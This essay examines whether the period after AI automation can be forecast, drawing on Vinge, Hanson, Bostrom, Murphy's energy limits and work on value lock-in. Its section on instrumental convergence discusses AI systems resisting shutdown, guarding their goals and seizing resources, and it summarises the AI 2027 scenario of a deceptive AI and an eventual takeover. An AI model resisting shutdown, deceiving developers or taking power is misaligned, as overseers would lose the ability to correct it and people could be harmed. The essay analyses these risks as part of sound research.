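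In his replies to the critics, Vinge retreated to the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", and kept the strong version only as an intuition. Hanson, in an email titled *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, found this milder claim hard to object to. He agreed that it is very difficult to picture what our descendants might become if they kept improving their technology for a billion years, and thought the real disagreement was about timing. Late in the discussion, Hanson complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

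The strong version is still in circulation, however, and there are at least five separate arguments for it.

### Minds smarter than ours

- Minds much smarter than ours will make the important decisions after automation.
- To predict a mind's decisions, one has to be able to reproduce its thinking.
- Nobody can reproduce the thinking of a mind much smarter than their own.
- Therefore nobody can predict what will happen after automation.

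Vinge supports the third premise by separating two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human-level mind that runs very fast, perhaps a million times as fast as ours. "Strong" superhumanity is a difference in quality. He illustrates the difference by asking whether a dog's mind, run at high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

The argument fails at the second premise, because people can often predict a result without predicting the decisions that lead to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the example of a weak chess player watching a much stronger one. If the weak player could predict every move, they could play just as well by making those moves themselves. They can't, but they can still be nearly certain who will win. Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty" for the way we become less sure of a player's moves but more sure of the result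 as the player gets better.

Chess ratings put numbers on this. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

That gives 76% for a gap of 200 points, 91% for 400 and 99% for 800. But a spectator who had a 50% chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves would have about one chance in a trillion of guessing forty in a row.

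But chess is an unusually easy case. The spectator knows the rules, knows that both sides want to win, and knows that one player is far stronger. A beginner watching two grandmasters can't say who will win. And if the stronger player secretly wanted to lose, the beginner would be confidently wrong. Similarly, we could expect a superhuman AI to get what it wanted, but we could predict little about the future from this if we didn't know what it wanted or if it had equals who wanted something else.

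In 1998, Bostrom suggested a way to partly predict this period. People will build these machines, so the machines' goals will probably come from a fairly short list of things that influential people value. For each goal, a forecaster could try to work out which arrangement of the world would satisfy it best, and expect the world to settle into one of those arrangements. Bostrom admitted that a serious mistake by the builders could produce a goal nobody intended, that the best arrangement might be hard to compute, and that we might be unable to imagine living in it even if we could describe it.

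Vinge said that superhuman minds would baffle us as completely as we baffle goldfish. Hanson replied that goldfish fail to understand us because they don't seem to grasp abstract ideas, whereas people do, and also have language and several sciences of mind to help them. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He suggested that the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person but have extraordinarily good intuition.

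Hal Finney, who took part in the email discussion, thought the comparison underrates even insects. A butterfly knows nothing about human society, but it flies away from large animals, and so in effect predicts well enough what a child with a net will do. If butterflies can predict the human behavior that matters to them, perhaps we can do the same with superhuman minds. But butterflies have had millions of years to adapt to large animals. They have no instinct for avoiding pesticides, which are a better comparison for what people might face from a new kind of mind.

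### Speed

- Change after automation will be many times faster than now.
- When growth is fast, a small mistake about its rate soon becomes a huge mistake about its level.
- Therefore forecasts for even a few decades ahead will be worthless.

Vinge thought that developments people had expected in "a million years", if ever, would probably happen within the next century.

The second premise follows from how growth compounds. If output grows continuously at a rate *g*, then after *t* years it has multiplied by e^(*gt*). A forecaster who gets the rate wrong by ε therefore misstates the level by a factor of e^(ε*t*). Over twenty years, a mistake of 1 percentage point in a 3% rate misstates the level by a factor of e^0.2, or 1.2. A mistake of 10 points in a 30% rate misstates it by e², or 7.4. (If growth compounds once a year instead, and the true rate is 40% rather than 30%, the second factor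 is 4.4.)

| Growth rate | Mistake in the rate | Level wrong after 2 years by | Level wrong after 20 years by | Time until the level is wrong by a factor of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1 point | 1.02 times | 1.2 times | 20 years |
| 30% | 10 points | 1.2 times | 7.4 times | 2 years |
| 100% | 33 points | 1.9 times | 735 times | 7 months |

In every row, the forecaster is wrong about the growth rate by a third. Output doubles every 23 years at 3% and every 2.3 years at 30%, so twenty years is less than one doubling in the first row and nearly nine in the second. After the same number of doublings, both forecasts are equally far off. Measured in doublings, the future is no harder to predict than it was before, but the forecaster reaches the same level of uncertainty sooner.

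Speed therefore doesn't set a particular date beyond which prediction is impossible. Tyler makes a similar point about prediction in general. Some things are unpredictable a few seconds ahead and others are predictable for billions of years, so prediction doesn't fail for everything at the same moment.

Forecasting after automation might be no harder per doubling of the economy than it was before, but people plan in calendar years, because a child still takes eighteen years to grow up. On the population figures that Michael Kremer used, the human population has doubled about eleven times since 10,000 BC. An economy growing at 30% a year would double eleven times in 25 years. Forecasting that far ahead could be like asking a hunter-gatherer to predict the present day.

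Forecasters may also make larger proportional mistakes about an economy nobody has seen. If they can't tell whether it will grow at 10% or 100% a year, compounded continuously, their estimates of output after twenty years differ by a factor of about 66 million.

Some forecasts are still possible because growth has to end. Suppose, for illustration, that output can't rise beyond a million times its present level. With continuous compounding, an economy growing at 30% a year would reach that ceiling in 46 years, and one growing at 40% would reach it in 35. Mistaking one rate for the other would ruin a forecast of output in the twentieth year, but it would shift the date of reaching the ceiling by about eleven years and wouldn't change the final level.

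### Discoveries nobody has made yet

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that the course of history was unpredictable for reasons that have nothing to do with automation. His argument, in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, goes roughly like this:

- The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
- Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know.
- Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

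The second premise is nearly a matter of logic. A physicist who had fully described the transistor in 1900 would have invented it then. Popper argued more generally that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results.

This rules out forecasts of what a future discovery will contain, and of anything that depends on the content, but not forecasts that there will be discoveries or of how much difference they will make. Nobody in 2013 knew which improvements would make solar panels cheaper, but anyone could have correctly predicted the fall in price by extending the trend. Popper also allowed conditional predictions, such as an economist's forecast of what will happen if a government fixes a price.

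The argument also doesn't rule out knowing what future technology can't do. Nielsen, who also commented on Vinge in 1998, gave two examples. Einstein's 1905 theory implies that anyone who could send a signal faster than light could send one into the past, which is a strong reason to think that nobody will ever send a signal faster than light. In 1982, physicists using only facts known since the 1920s proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. We may therefore be able to find more limits on far-future machines without any new physics. Vinge was more cautious and suspected that some barriers we consider immovable are misconceptions.

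Popper's argument also applied to the 1960s, and people predicted many things about that decade. So it doesn't explain why the period after automation would be especially unpredictable, unless knowledge grows much faster then, which it might. If progress were ten times as fast as it is now, the next thirty years would contain three hundred years of discoveries at the current rate, and forecasting them would be like forecasting 2026 from 1726. A good astronomer in 1726 could have worked out roughly when the solar eclipse of August 2026 would happen, but could not have known that people would travel by plane to see it.

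### A curve that goes to infinity

Another argument is that nobody can predict anything beyond the date when the hyperbola fitted to past growth reaches infinity. But an infinite result only shows that the formula has stopped describing the world, as von Foerster's did.

The equations for a dripping tap are a simpler example. As a drop forms, the neck of water above it gets thinner, and in the equations the speed of the water there becomes infinite at the moment the neck breaks. A real drop falls off, and physicists can predict its size quite well because the infinity affects only the thread of water at the break.

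Vinge himself rejected the argument. He said the greatest weakness of the word "singularity" was probably its suggestion of something infinite, which he had certainly not meant. He intended the word as it is used in mathematical modelling, for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it, so his usage leaves room for a better model.

Tyler adds that steady exponential growth has no special point, since every stretch of the curve looks like every other. He also complains that writers on the subject can't decide between two images from physics, the singularity inside a black hole and the event horizon around it. The images suggest different things. Physicists can predict what happens to an object as it crosses the horizon, but nobody outside can see it afterwards. Their equations break down only near the singularity. Fast growth doesn't hide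 later events as a horizon does, and it isn't a reason to think that every model will break down.

Someone who thinks the period after automation is unpredictable could still reply that when a model fails, forecasters need another to replace it. Physicists could use their understanding of surface tension, and demographers could use birth and death rates. If forecasters of the period after automation have nothing comparable, they can't predict it, but the cause is the lack of a replacement model rather than the infinity in the old one.

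### Patterns that depended on people

- Every forecast extends some pattern from the past into the future.
- The patterns behind successful social forecasts depended on human labour, human lifespans and human institutions.
- After automation, these will no longer limit what happens.
- Therefore forecasters will have no pattern left to extend.

This argument comes closest to what Vinge meant by discarding old models, and unlike Popper's, it is about automation. Pacific Standard's *The Singularity Could Destroy Us All*, a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, states its first premise, that we need at least a few stable background assumptions to predict anything.

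The young Yudkowsky took the argument to its extreme in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He wrote that our assumptions about the world come from evolution, large-scale physics and the game theory of mortal beings, and that none of these would survive the singularity. As a test, he proposed that anyone who argues about life after it should be able to program the argument into a machine that starts with no human assumptions.

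That test is useful even to people who don't share his conclusion, because some familiar patterns pass it and others don't.

| Pattern | What it depends on | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Factories take decades to benefit from a new technology | people retraining and reorganising | could disappear |
| Today's births largely determine the number of adults in 2050 | human growth and lifespans | holds for people, but not for machine workers |
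| Solar modules get about 10% cheaper each year | human research and investment | could speed up or stop |
| No signal travels faster than light | physics | remains |
| Competitors who waste resources fall behind | scarcity and rivalry | remains if there are still rivals |

The last two rows show the main objection to the argument, which is that its second premise covers only some of the patterns forecasters can use. Bostrom gave examples of both kinds of pattern in 1998. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and thought that if several independent agents competed, economics would make some of their behaviour predictable.

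Those who call the period unpredictable argue that the patterns surviving automation would constrain the future only loosely. The speed of light prevents anyone from reaching the nearest star in less than about four years, but we can't infer from it whether anyone will go. The patterns that would disappear are the ones that used to make narrower predictions possible. Automation could remove these more thoroughly than earlier upheavals did, because it could be the first to replace the decision-makers. Farmers and factory workers lived very differently from hunters, but the people making decisions still grew old, raised children and worried about what the neighbours thought.

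But the third premise is a forecast too, and it may be wrong. If people keep control of the machines through ownership or law, their habits and institutions will still affect what happens. The philosopher Max More argued in the 1998 discussion that a superintelligence would need money and people's cooperation to change the world, and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. Vinge thought it plausible that superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on anyone they had left behind. Which of them is right depends largely on how fast takeoff is and who controls the machines during it, so anyone unsure about these things should also be unsure how many of the old patterns will disappear.

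### Details, dates and broad outcomes

Whether the period after automation is unpredictable depends on what one wants to predict. It could be a detail (which technology supplies the energy), a date (the year output reaches a thousand times today's), or a broad outcome (whether people are still alive).

| Argument | Details | Dates | Broad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smarter minds | unpredictable | little effect | unpredictable if we don't know their goals, or if equals compete |
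| Speed | much harder | unpredictable more than a few doublings ahead | little effect if growth ends at a limit |
| Undiscovered knowledge | unpredictable | very uncertain | unpredictable only where the outcome depends on what is discovered |
| Infinite curve | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Lost patterns | unpredictable | very uncertain | harder, but physics and competition remain |

The arguments for unpredictability are convincing about details. Even a forecaster who knew a superhuman mind's goals couldn't list the inventions it would use to achieve them. Dates are nearly as hard to predict, because the lags that once helped forecasters estimate them might or might not shrink from decades to months.

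Broad outcomes are different, because no argument in the table shows that all of them are unpredictable. The most serious difficulty is that we may not know what goals the most capable machines will have. But this is partly because people haven't yet built them or decided who will control them. An election five years away is hard to predict for the same sort of reason, because people haven't yet made the choices that will decide it, but they don't conclude that prediction is impossible five years ahead.

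Nielsen also noted in 1998 that prediction doesn't require certainty. The result of the 1996 American presidential election wasn't certain in advance, but Bill Clinton was much more likely to win than Bob Dole, and saying so was a useful prediction. Someone who denies that any such prediction is possible about the post-automation period would have to treat every outcome as equally likely. This can't be done consistently, because the probabilities depend on how the outcomes are divided. If the two outcomes are that people survive or die out, extinction gets 50%. If survival is divided into three kinds, extinction gets 25%, although nobody has learned anything new.

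Hanson preferred to describe the future as a fog. We see less the further we look, as people always have, but there is no point where we suddenly see nothing. The fog also recedes as we walk into it, so a forecaster a year before superhuman AI will know things that nobody knows now. Another commentator, Damien Sullivan, thought that researchers at the forefront could probably follow events as they happened, which is different from predicting them decades earlier.

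Hanson was most bothered that people had begun to treat "unknowable" as a reason to stop thinking. Some of Vinge's admirers scolded anyone who tried to analyse the later period, and Hanson asked Vinge to rebuke them. Vinge answered that he enjoyed such speculation, and that if the change came slowly enough for people to influence it, speculating about superhuman minds would be "a matter of life and death".

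## What can forecasting methods still say about that period?

Even if familiar trends break after automation, forecasters can reason from things that wouldn't change, such as the laws of physics or the effects of competition. They can predict few dates and hardly any details this way, but they can rule out some futures and show which broad outcomes follow from stated assumptions.

### What physics rules out

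Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, asks how long the economy could keep growing at 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the richest countries. After 8,200 years it would have multiplied by

1.02⁸²⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁷⁰.

Our galaxy has fewer than 10⁷⁰ atoms, and in 8,200 years even light couldn't reach much matter outside it, so each atom would have to support several economies the size of today's world economy. Karnofsky concludes that growth at this rate will end within 10,000 years.

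The limit on economic growth depends on the number of doublings, and an automated economy could get through them much faster than today's. Karnofsky's *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?* paraphrases a common response to this limit, which is to call back in a few thousand years. That is reasonable if growth stays at 2%, but Karnofsky calculates that an economy could double every year for at most about 250 years, or every month for at most 20. The solar system's resources alone would run out sooner. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes Robin Hanson's estimate that the solar system has about 10⁵⁷ atoms, so yearly doublings would reach one present-day economy per atom after 189 years.

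Energy sets tighter limits. In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Thomas Murphy starts from the world's present energy use of about 18 terawatts and assumes it grows 2.3% a year, close to the historical rate. At that rate, energy use grows tenfold each century. The first column of figures below is his, and the others apply the same tenfold steps to faster growth.

| Energy use equals | Years at 2.3% growth | Years at 30% | Years at 100% |
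|---|---|---|---|
| all sunlight reaching Earth | 400 | 35 | 13 |
| the Sun's entire output | 1,300 | 114 | 43 |
| the output of every star in the galaxy | 2,400 | 211 | 80 |

The schedule in the last row is impossible because light takes about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. The first row is also out of reach on Earth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Murphy calculates that with 2.3% annual growth in energy use, the planet's surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. If energy use keeps pace with output, growth of 30% a year can last only a few decades on Earth before it slows or moves into space. This holds however intelligent the machines are, unless our understanding of heat is badly wrong.

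Output could grow without using more energy if people created more value from the same resources. The energy used per dollar of output has been falling by about 1% a year, but efficiency has limits. LED lamps, for example, are already within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum for white light. Murphy also considers an economy in which physical growth stops when half of output comes from activities that use hardly any resources, such as counselling or trading art. If total output kept growing at 2.3% a year, the physical half would shrink to 5% of the economy after a century and 0.5% after two. Food and energy would then be nearly free, even though everybody needs them and nobody could supply more. One person could buy all of them and raise the price, so Murphy expects their share to stop falling and total growth to end.

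The limits on energy and matter are firm, but this economic step, from those limits to a limit on wealth, is only likely to hold. Farming has shrunk to a few per cent of output in rich countries without anybody cornering the food supply, although harvests were growing at the time. On his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky tries a more generous version, in which every atom in the galaxy somehow supports a person having a perfect year. Another 1,200 years of 2% growth would make each of those years 20 billion times better. That is hard to believe, but atoms can be arranged in vastly more ways than there are atoms, and nobody knows how valuable the best arrangement would be.

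The firm physical limits are also very high. A civilisation using the Sun's whole output would have about ten trillion times as much energy as ours, but we can't use physics to predict whether anyone will want that much energy or what they would do with it.

### A society worked out from economics

Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) is the most ambitious attempt to fill those gaps. Hanson assumes that engineers can scan a human brain in enough detail to run it on a computer. This emulation, or "em", thinks and feels like the original person, but anyone with the hardware can copy it. He assumes as few other inventions as possible and uses standard results, mostly from economics, to work out what kind of society would follow.

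The central result is that wages fall to roughly the cost of running an em. Suppose an em can earn $50,000 a year and its hardware costs $1,000 a year (both figures are invented). Copying it is then very profitable, so people keep making copies until competition among the copies pushes the wage down close to $1,000. Kremer's farmers ended up at subsistence in the same way, because more food led to more people. Total output becomes enormous, but the typical worker earns barely enough to keep running. Employers copy the most productive workers, so most ems descend from a few hundred people. The economy doubles every few weeks or months. Ordinary humans can't compete for jobs, so they live on their investments, if they have any.

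Hanson's first assumption, that brain emulation would arrive before other kinds of human-level AI, now looks unlikely. By 2026 developers had come much closer to human-level AI by training neural networks, while nobody had emulated a human brain. The wage argument still applies, since any software worker can be copied. Much of his other analysis doesn't, because he relied on ems having human psychology when he worked out how they would befriend each other, rest and retire.

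Some critics also accepted the premise but drew different conclusions. The economist Bryan Caplan thought owners would select for obedience, so ems would be more like slaves than wage earners. Scott Alexander, reviewing the book in 2016, worried that competition would eventually remove whatever made the workers resemble people. Both used ordinary economic reasoning. They reached different answers because they assumed different property rights or different limits on editing a mind, and economic theory can't supply those assumptions. For example, a law against copying workers without their consent could keep wages far above the cost of hardware.

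### Goals that lead to the same behaviour

Forecasting the behaviour of very capable machines is hard partly because nobody knows what goals they will have. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that some of their behaviour can be predicted without knowing those goals. A machine with the goal of proving theorems and one with the goal of planting trees both need electricity, and neither can make progress if someone switches it off. Nick Bostrom developed the idea in 2012 under the name "instrumental convergence". He expected intelligent agents with almost any final goal to protect themselves and their goals, improve their own abilities and acquire resources.

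A simple example shows how one can predict an agent's behaviour without knowing its goal. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to a single outcome, and the second leads to nine others, from which the agent can pick later. If the agent ranks the ten outcomes in a random order, its favourite is behind the second door 90% of the time. Being switched off is like the first door because it leaves nothing further to choose, so an agent would prefer to stay on under most randomly chosen goals.

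The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the claim with decision theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) and found less convergence than Bostrom expected. Agents with random desires tend to preserve those desires, keep their options open and leave less to chance. Gallow found no general tendency to pursue the other goals on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. He concluded that the results only weakly support Bostrom's fears of catastrophe.

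The model with the doors has two further weaknesses. The 90% depends on counting nine outcomes behind the second door, and someone who counted them as one would get 50%. Developers also don't choose a machine's goals at random. They might train it to accept being switched off, or accidentally train it to resist by rewarding it for finishing long tasks whatever gets in the way.

We can expect a machine with a large unfinished project to have some reason to avoid interference. We don't know how strong that reason would be compared with everything else the machine has learned, or whether it would get resources by trade or by force.

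### What competition favours

Selection arguments require only that some agents grow faster than others, not that any agent wants power. Suppose that after automation one group of owners reinvests more than the rest, so its wealth grows at a continuous rate of 40% a year while everyone else's grows at 30%. The group starts with 1% of all wealth. The ratio of its wealth to everyone else's is multiplied by e^(0.1*t*) after *t* years, so it owns half of everything after 46 years and 99% after 92. At rates of 4% and 3%, closer to today's, reaching those shares would take 460 and 919 years.

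If nobody coordinates to prevent it, most resources should therefore end up with agents that save, copy themselves and expand, and that spend little on anything else. This can happen without anyone intending it, just as farming replaced hunting without a collective decision. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) suggests that farming then led people to accept more hierarchy, because larger settlements favoured hierarchy.

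We can infer less from this argument about what the winners would value. An agent that hopes to fill the galaxy with music in a million years has as much reason to reinvest today as one that values only growth. Finnveden and colleagues consider it plausible that AI systems will be equally good at gaining power whatever their final goals are. In that case, competition would eliminate impatient owners, who prefer to spend now, but would do little to favor some patient owners over others. Growth also has to slow near the physical limits. After that, the survivors might be those best at defending what they have, who could be a different group from those that grew fastest.

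Coordination could stop the process much earlier. Will MacAskill favours institutions that limit competition between values, because military or economic success doesn't show that a society's values are good. Hanson disagrees in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He guesses that values would converge much faster if central powers had the authority to regulate competition, because they could then impose their own values.

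### Could the later future be easier to predict?

Finnveden and colleagues think human-level AI, in the strict sense, would make it possible to keep some features of society fixed for millions of years. They call a feature locked in at some moment if its long-run outcome was really uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Human extinction is one example. They are more interested in the lock-in of values, and their argument has three steps.

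First, an institution could store its values exactly. Later readers of a written constitution argue about what its words mean, but a digital mind that understands the founders' intentions can answer questions about new cases. Keeping several copies of that mind protects it from damage. If each copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being corrupted in a year, and someone repairs the damaged copies annually, the majority of nine independent copies will be wrong about once in 80 million years. The institution would keep the copies far apart so that one earthquake could not destroy them all.

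Second, AI systems could carry out those values without drifting from them. The institution could regularly restart the original version of a mind and ask it to judge the decisions of versions that have been learning for centuries. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that can summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

Third, if the institution began with overwhelming military and economic power, it could keep that power. It could survive natural disasters that block out the Sun by using other sources of energy, and it could watch potential rivals closely enough to stop them from building dangerous weapons.

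Finnveden and colleagues then ask why earlier regimes didn't last. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years because other countries defeated it. Other regimes fell to rebellion, to new technology or to a successor with different ideas. A world government run by loyal machines might face none of these. (The death of rulers may matter less than one would expect. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would last only four years longer without ageing.)

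They are least confident in the second step, because they can't list every way a learning system's values might drift. They give at least a 20% probability that a society stable for a trillion years is feasible, but they say much less about whether anyone will build one.

Hanson finds the argument from immortality unconvincing. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members by centuries, yet their values change, and software stops working properly even if nobody alters it. Keeping an unchanged original copy of a mind partly solves this problem, but a mind from 2050 might badly misjudge a dispute in 3050 because the world would have changed. The institution could avoid such disputes by stopping progress in technology and philosophy, which would make it more stable but poorer. Hanson also doubts that any single power will take over.

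If the argument is right, the transition itself is the most unpredictable time. MacAskill gives the example of a roulette wheel. Nobody can follow the ball while the wheel spins, but it always comes to rest in one slot. Suppose, for illustration, that society has a 0.1% chance each year of settling permanently. The chance that it has settled would be 63% after 1,000 years and 99.995% after 10,000, a result that depends on the yearly chance staying well above zero. People living after a lock-in could forecast their future well, but we can't use this calculation to predict which state society would settle into or whose values those people would have.

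MacAskill estimates that the variance in how good the future will be should fall by about a third this century. Because variance is measured in squared units, the typical spread would fall by only about 18%, so most of the uncertainty would remain in 2100 even on his estimate. MacAskill also claims that societies are malleable early on and rigid later, which Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls contentious.

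Selection and lock-in also lead to conflicting predictions. Values that slow growth should disappear if rivals keep competing, but they could last indefinitely if one power or a binding treaty controls everyone. A forecaster who doesn't know which situation will arise can't choose between the two predictions.

### Planning without knowing which future will come

People who must act before these questions are settled can still use several methods. In their RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to prepare for a range of futures instead of relying on a single date. Language models wrote most of the report's first drafts and much of its final prose. The human researchers directed the work, checked it and corrected recurring errors, including citations of papers that don't exist. At least one mistake about the full-automation survey question remains, but the planning advice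 doesn't depend on it. Readers can judge that advice without trusting whoever drafted it.

One recommendation is to ask forecasters conditional questions, such as how likely a disaster is with and without a particular treaty. Answers of 10% with the treaty and 25% without it are more useful to a minister deciding whether to back it than a single estimate of 20%. But the treaty may not cause all of that difference. Governments might sign it only if they already trusted each other, and that trust might be the reason the disaster is less likely. To separate the two effects, the minister has to ask what would happen if the same governments, in the same circumstances, did or didn't sign.

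A scenario is a story that answers a long chain of conditional questions. *AI 2027* describes AI development month by month, with figures for computing power and research speed. It splits into two endings after a leading company finds evidence that its AI is deceiving it. In one, the company races on and the AIs eventually kill nearly everyone, and in the other it slows down and people keep control. Writing in this much detail forces authors to explain who does what and how, so readers can find the weak steps and later compare the early chapters with events.

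The detail also makes a scenario less likely to come true as a whole. If a story has twenty steps and each has a 90% chance of following from the last, the complete story has a 12% chance. But readers often find a story more believable as it gets more vivid.

Physical limits help to check such stories. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* imagines 10,000 robots landing on the asteroid Ceres in 2055 and building copies of themselves. Their number doubles every year until 2065 and every six months after that, reaching ten trillion by 2075. Ceres has a mass of about 9 × 10²⁰ kilograms, so there would still be enough material, with some 90,000 tonnes of rock per robot. At the same pace, there would be only a tonne per robot about eight years later. The scenario is therefore physically possible for twenty years but not thirty, though this doesn't make it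 probable.

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others developed at RAND, compares policies across many scenarios. Analysts run a model with thousands of combinations of assumptions, look for the combinations in which a policy fails badly, and change the policy to cope with them. The following example uses two futures, three policies and invented losses.

| Policy | Loss if automation is fast | Loss if it is slow | Largest regret |
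|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 0 | 80 |
| Build testing and monitoring capacity | 40 | 5 | 20 |
| Impose strict limits now | 20 | 50 | 50 |

A policy's regret is how much worse it does than the best policy for the future that occurs. If automation is fast, waiting loses 100 and the best policy, strict limits, loses 20, so waiting has a regret of 80. Building capacity isn't the best choice in either future, but it never does very badly.

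Sarma and colleagues look for policies with the same property, but without running a model of this kind. Their examples include government technical expertise, the capacity to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. They also describe the drawbacks of preparing too much. Early regulation can protect large companies from small ones, and the risk of catastrophe can seem to justify almost any expense. If the shortest timelines are right, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready in time. The post-automation period poses a deeper difficulty, because analysts can only test a policy against futures they have thought of.

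They also want decision-makers to agree in advance which developments should make them reconsider, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against making any response automatic. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and beaten benchmarks that were meant to last for years, and policy hardly changed. Experts may also disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed, as METR and Anthropic did.

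The right indicator depends on the policy. Rules about dangerous capabilities should apply before a model's release, based on what it can do, whereas help for displaced workers can wait until wages and employment show signs of displacement. But governments need years to set up retraining programmes and expand unemployment insurance, so they would have to do this before those signs appear.

### What are uncalibrated probabilities good for?

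A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. If such events happened 20% of the time instead, it would take around a hundred of them to show the error with much confidence. But there will be only one post-automation period to check forecasts against, as with the arrival of human-level AI. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts after extinction, and a lock-in could take thousands of years to confirm.

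Forecasts can also change what they predict. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years, became a target that chip companies planned around. Conversely, if a forecast of disaster persuades people to prevent it, the forecast looks wrong, although it may have been right about what would have happened otherwise.

Rough probabilities can still be enough for a decision. In the invented table above, building capacity has the lowest expected loss if the chance of fast automation is anywhere between 8% and 69%. Two officials who put that chance at 15% and 60% can therefore both build capacity without settling their disagreement. A third who puts it at 5% should wait, so it is worth checking whether that estimate is too low.

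Writing the numbers down also exposes contradictions. Someone might give a 20% chance to human extinction by 2100, 50% to a lasting lock-in with people still alive, and 50% to a future that is still open. These add up to 120%, so at least one is too high.

Probabilities can also help people find what they disagree about. Suppose one person gives a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and another gives 30%. If both think a machine takeover would have a 50% chance of leading to extinction, the first must give takeover a 10% chance and the second 60%. They therefore disagree about whether a takeover will happen, and tests of how machines behave when people try to correct them or switch them off could change one of their minds within a few years.
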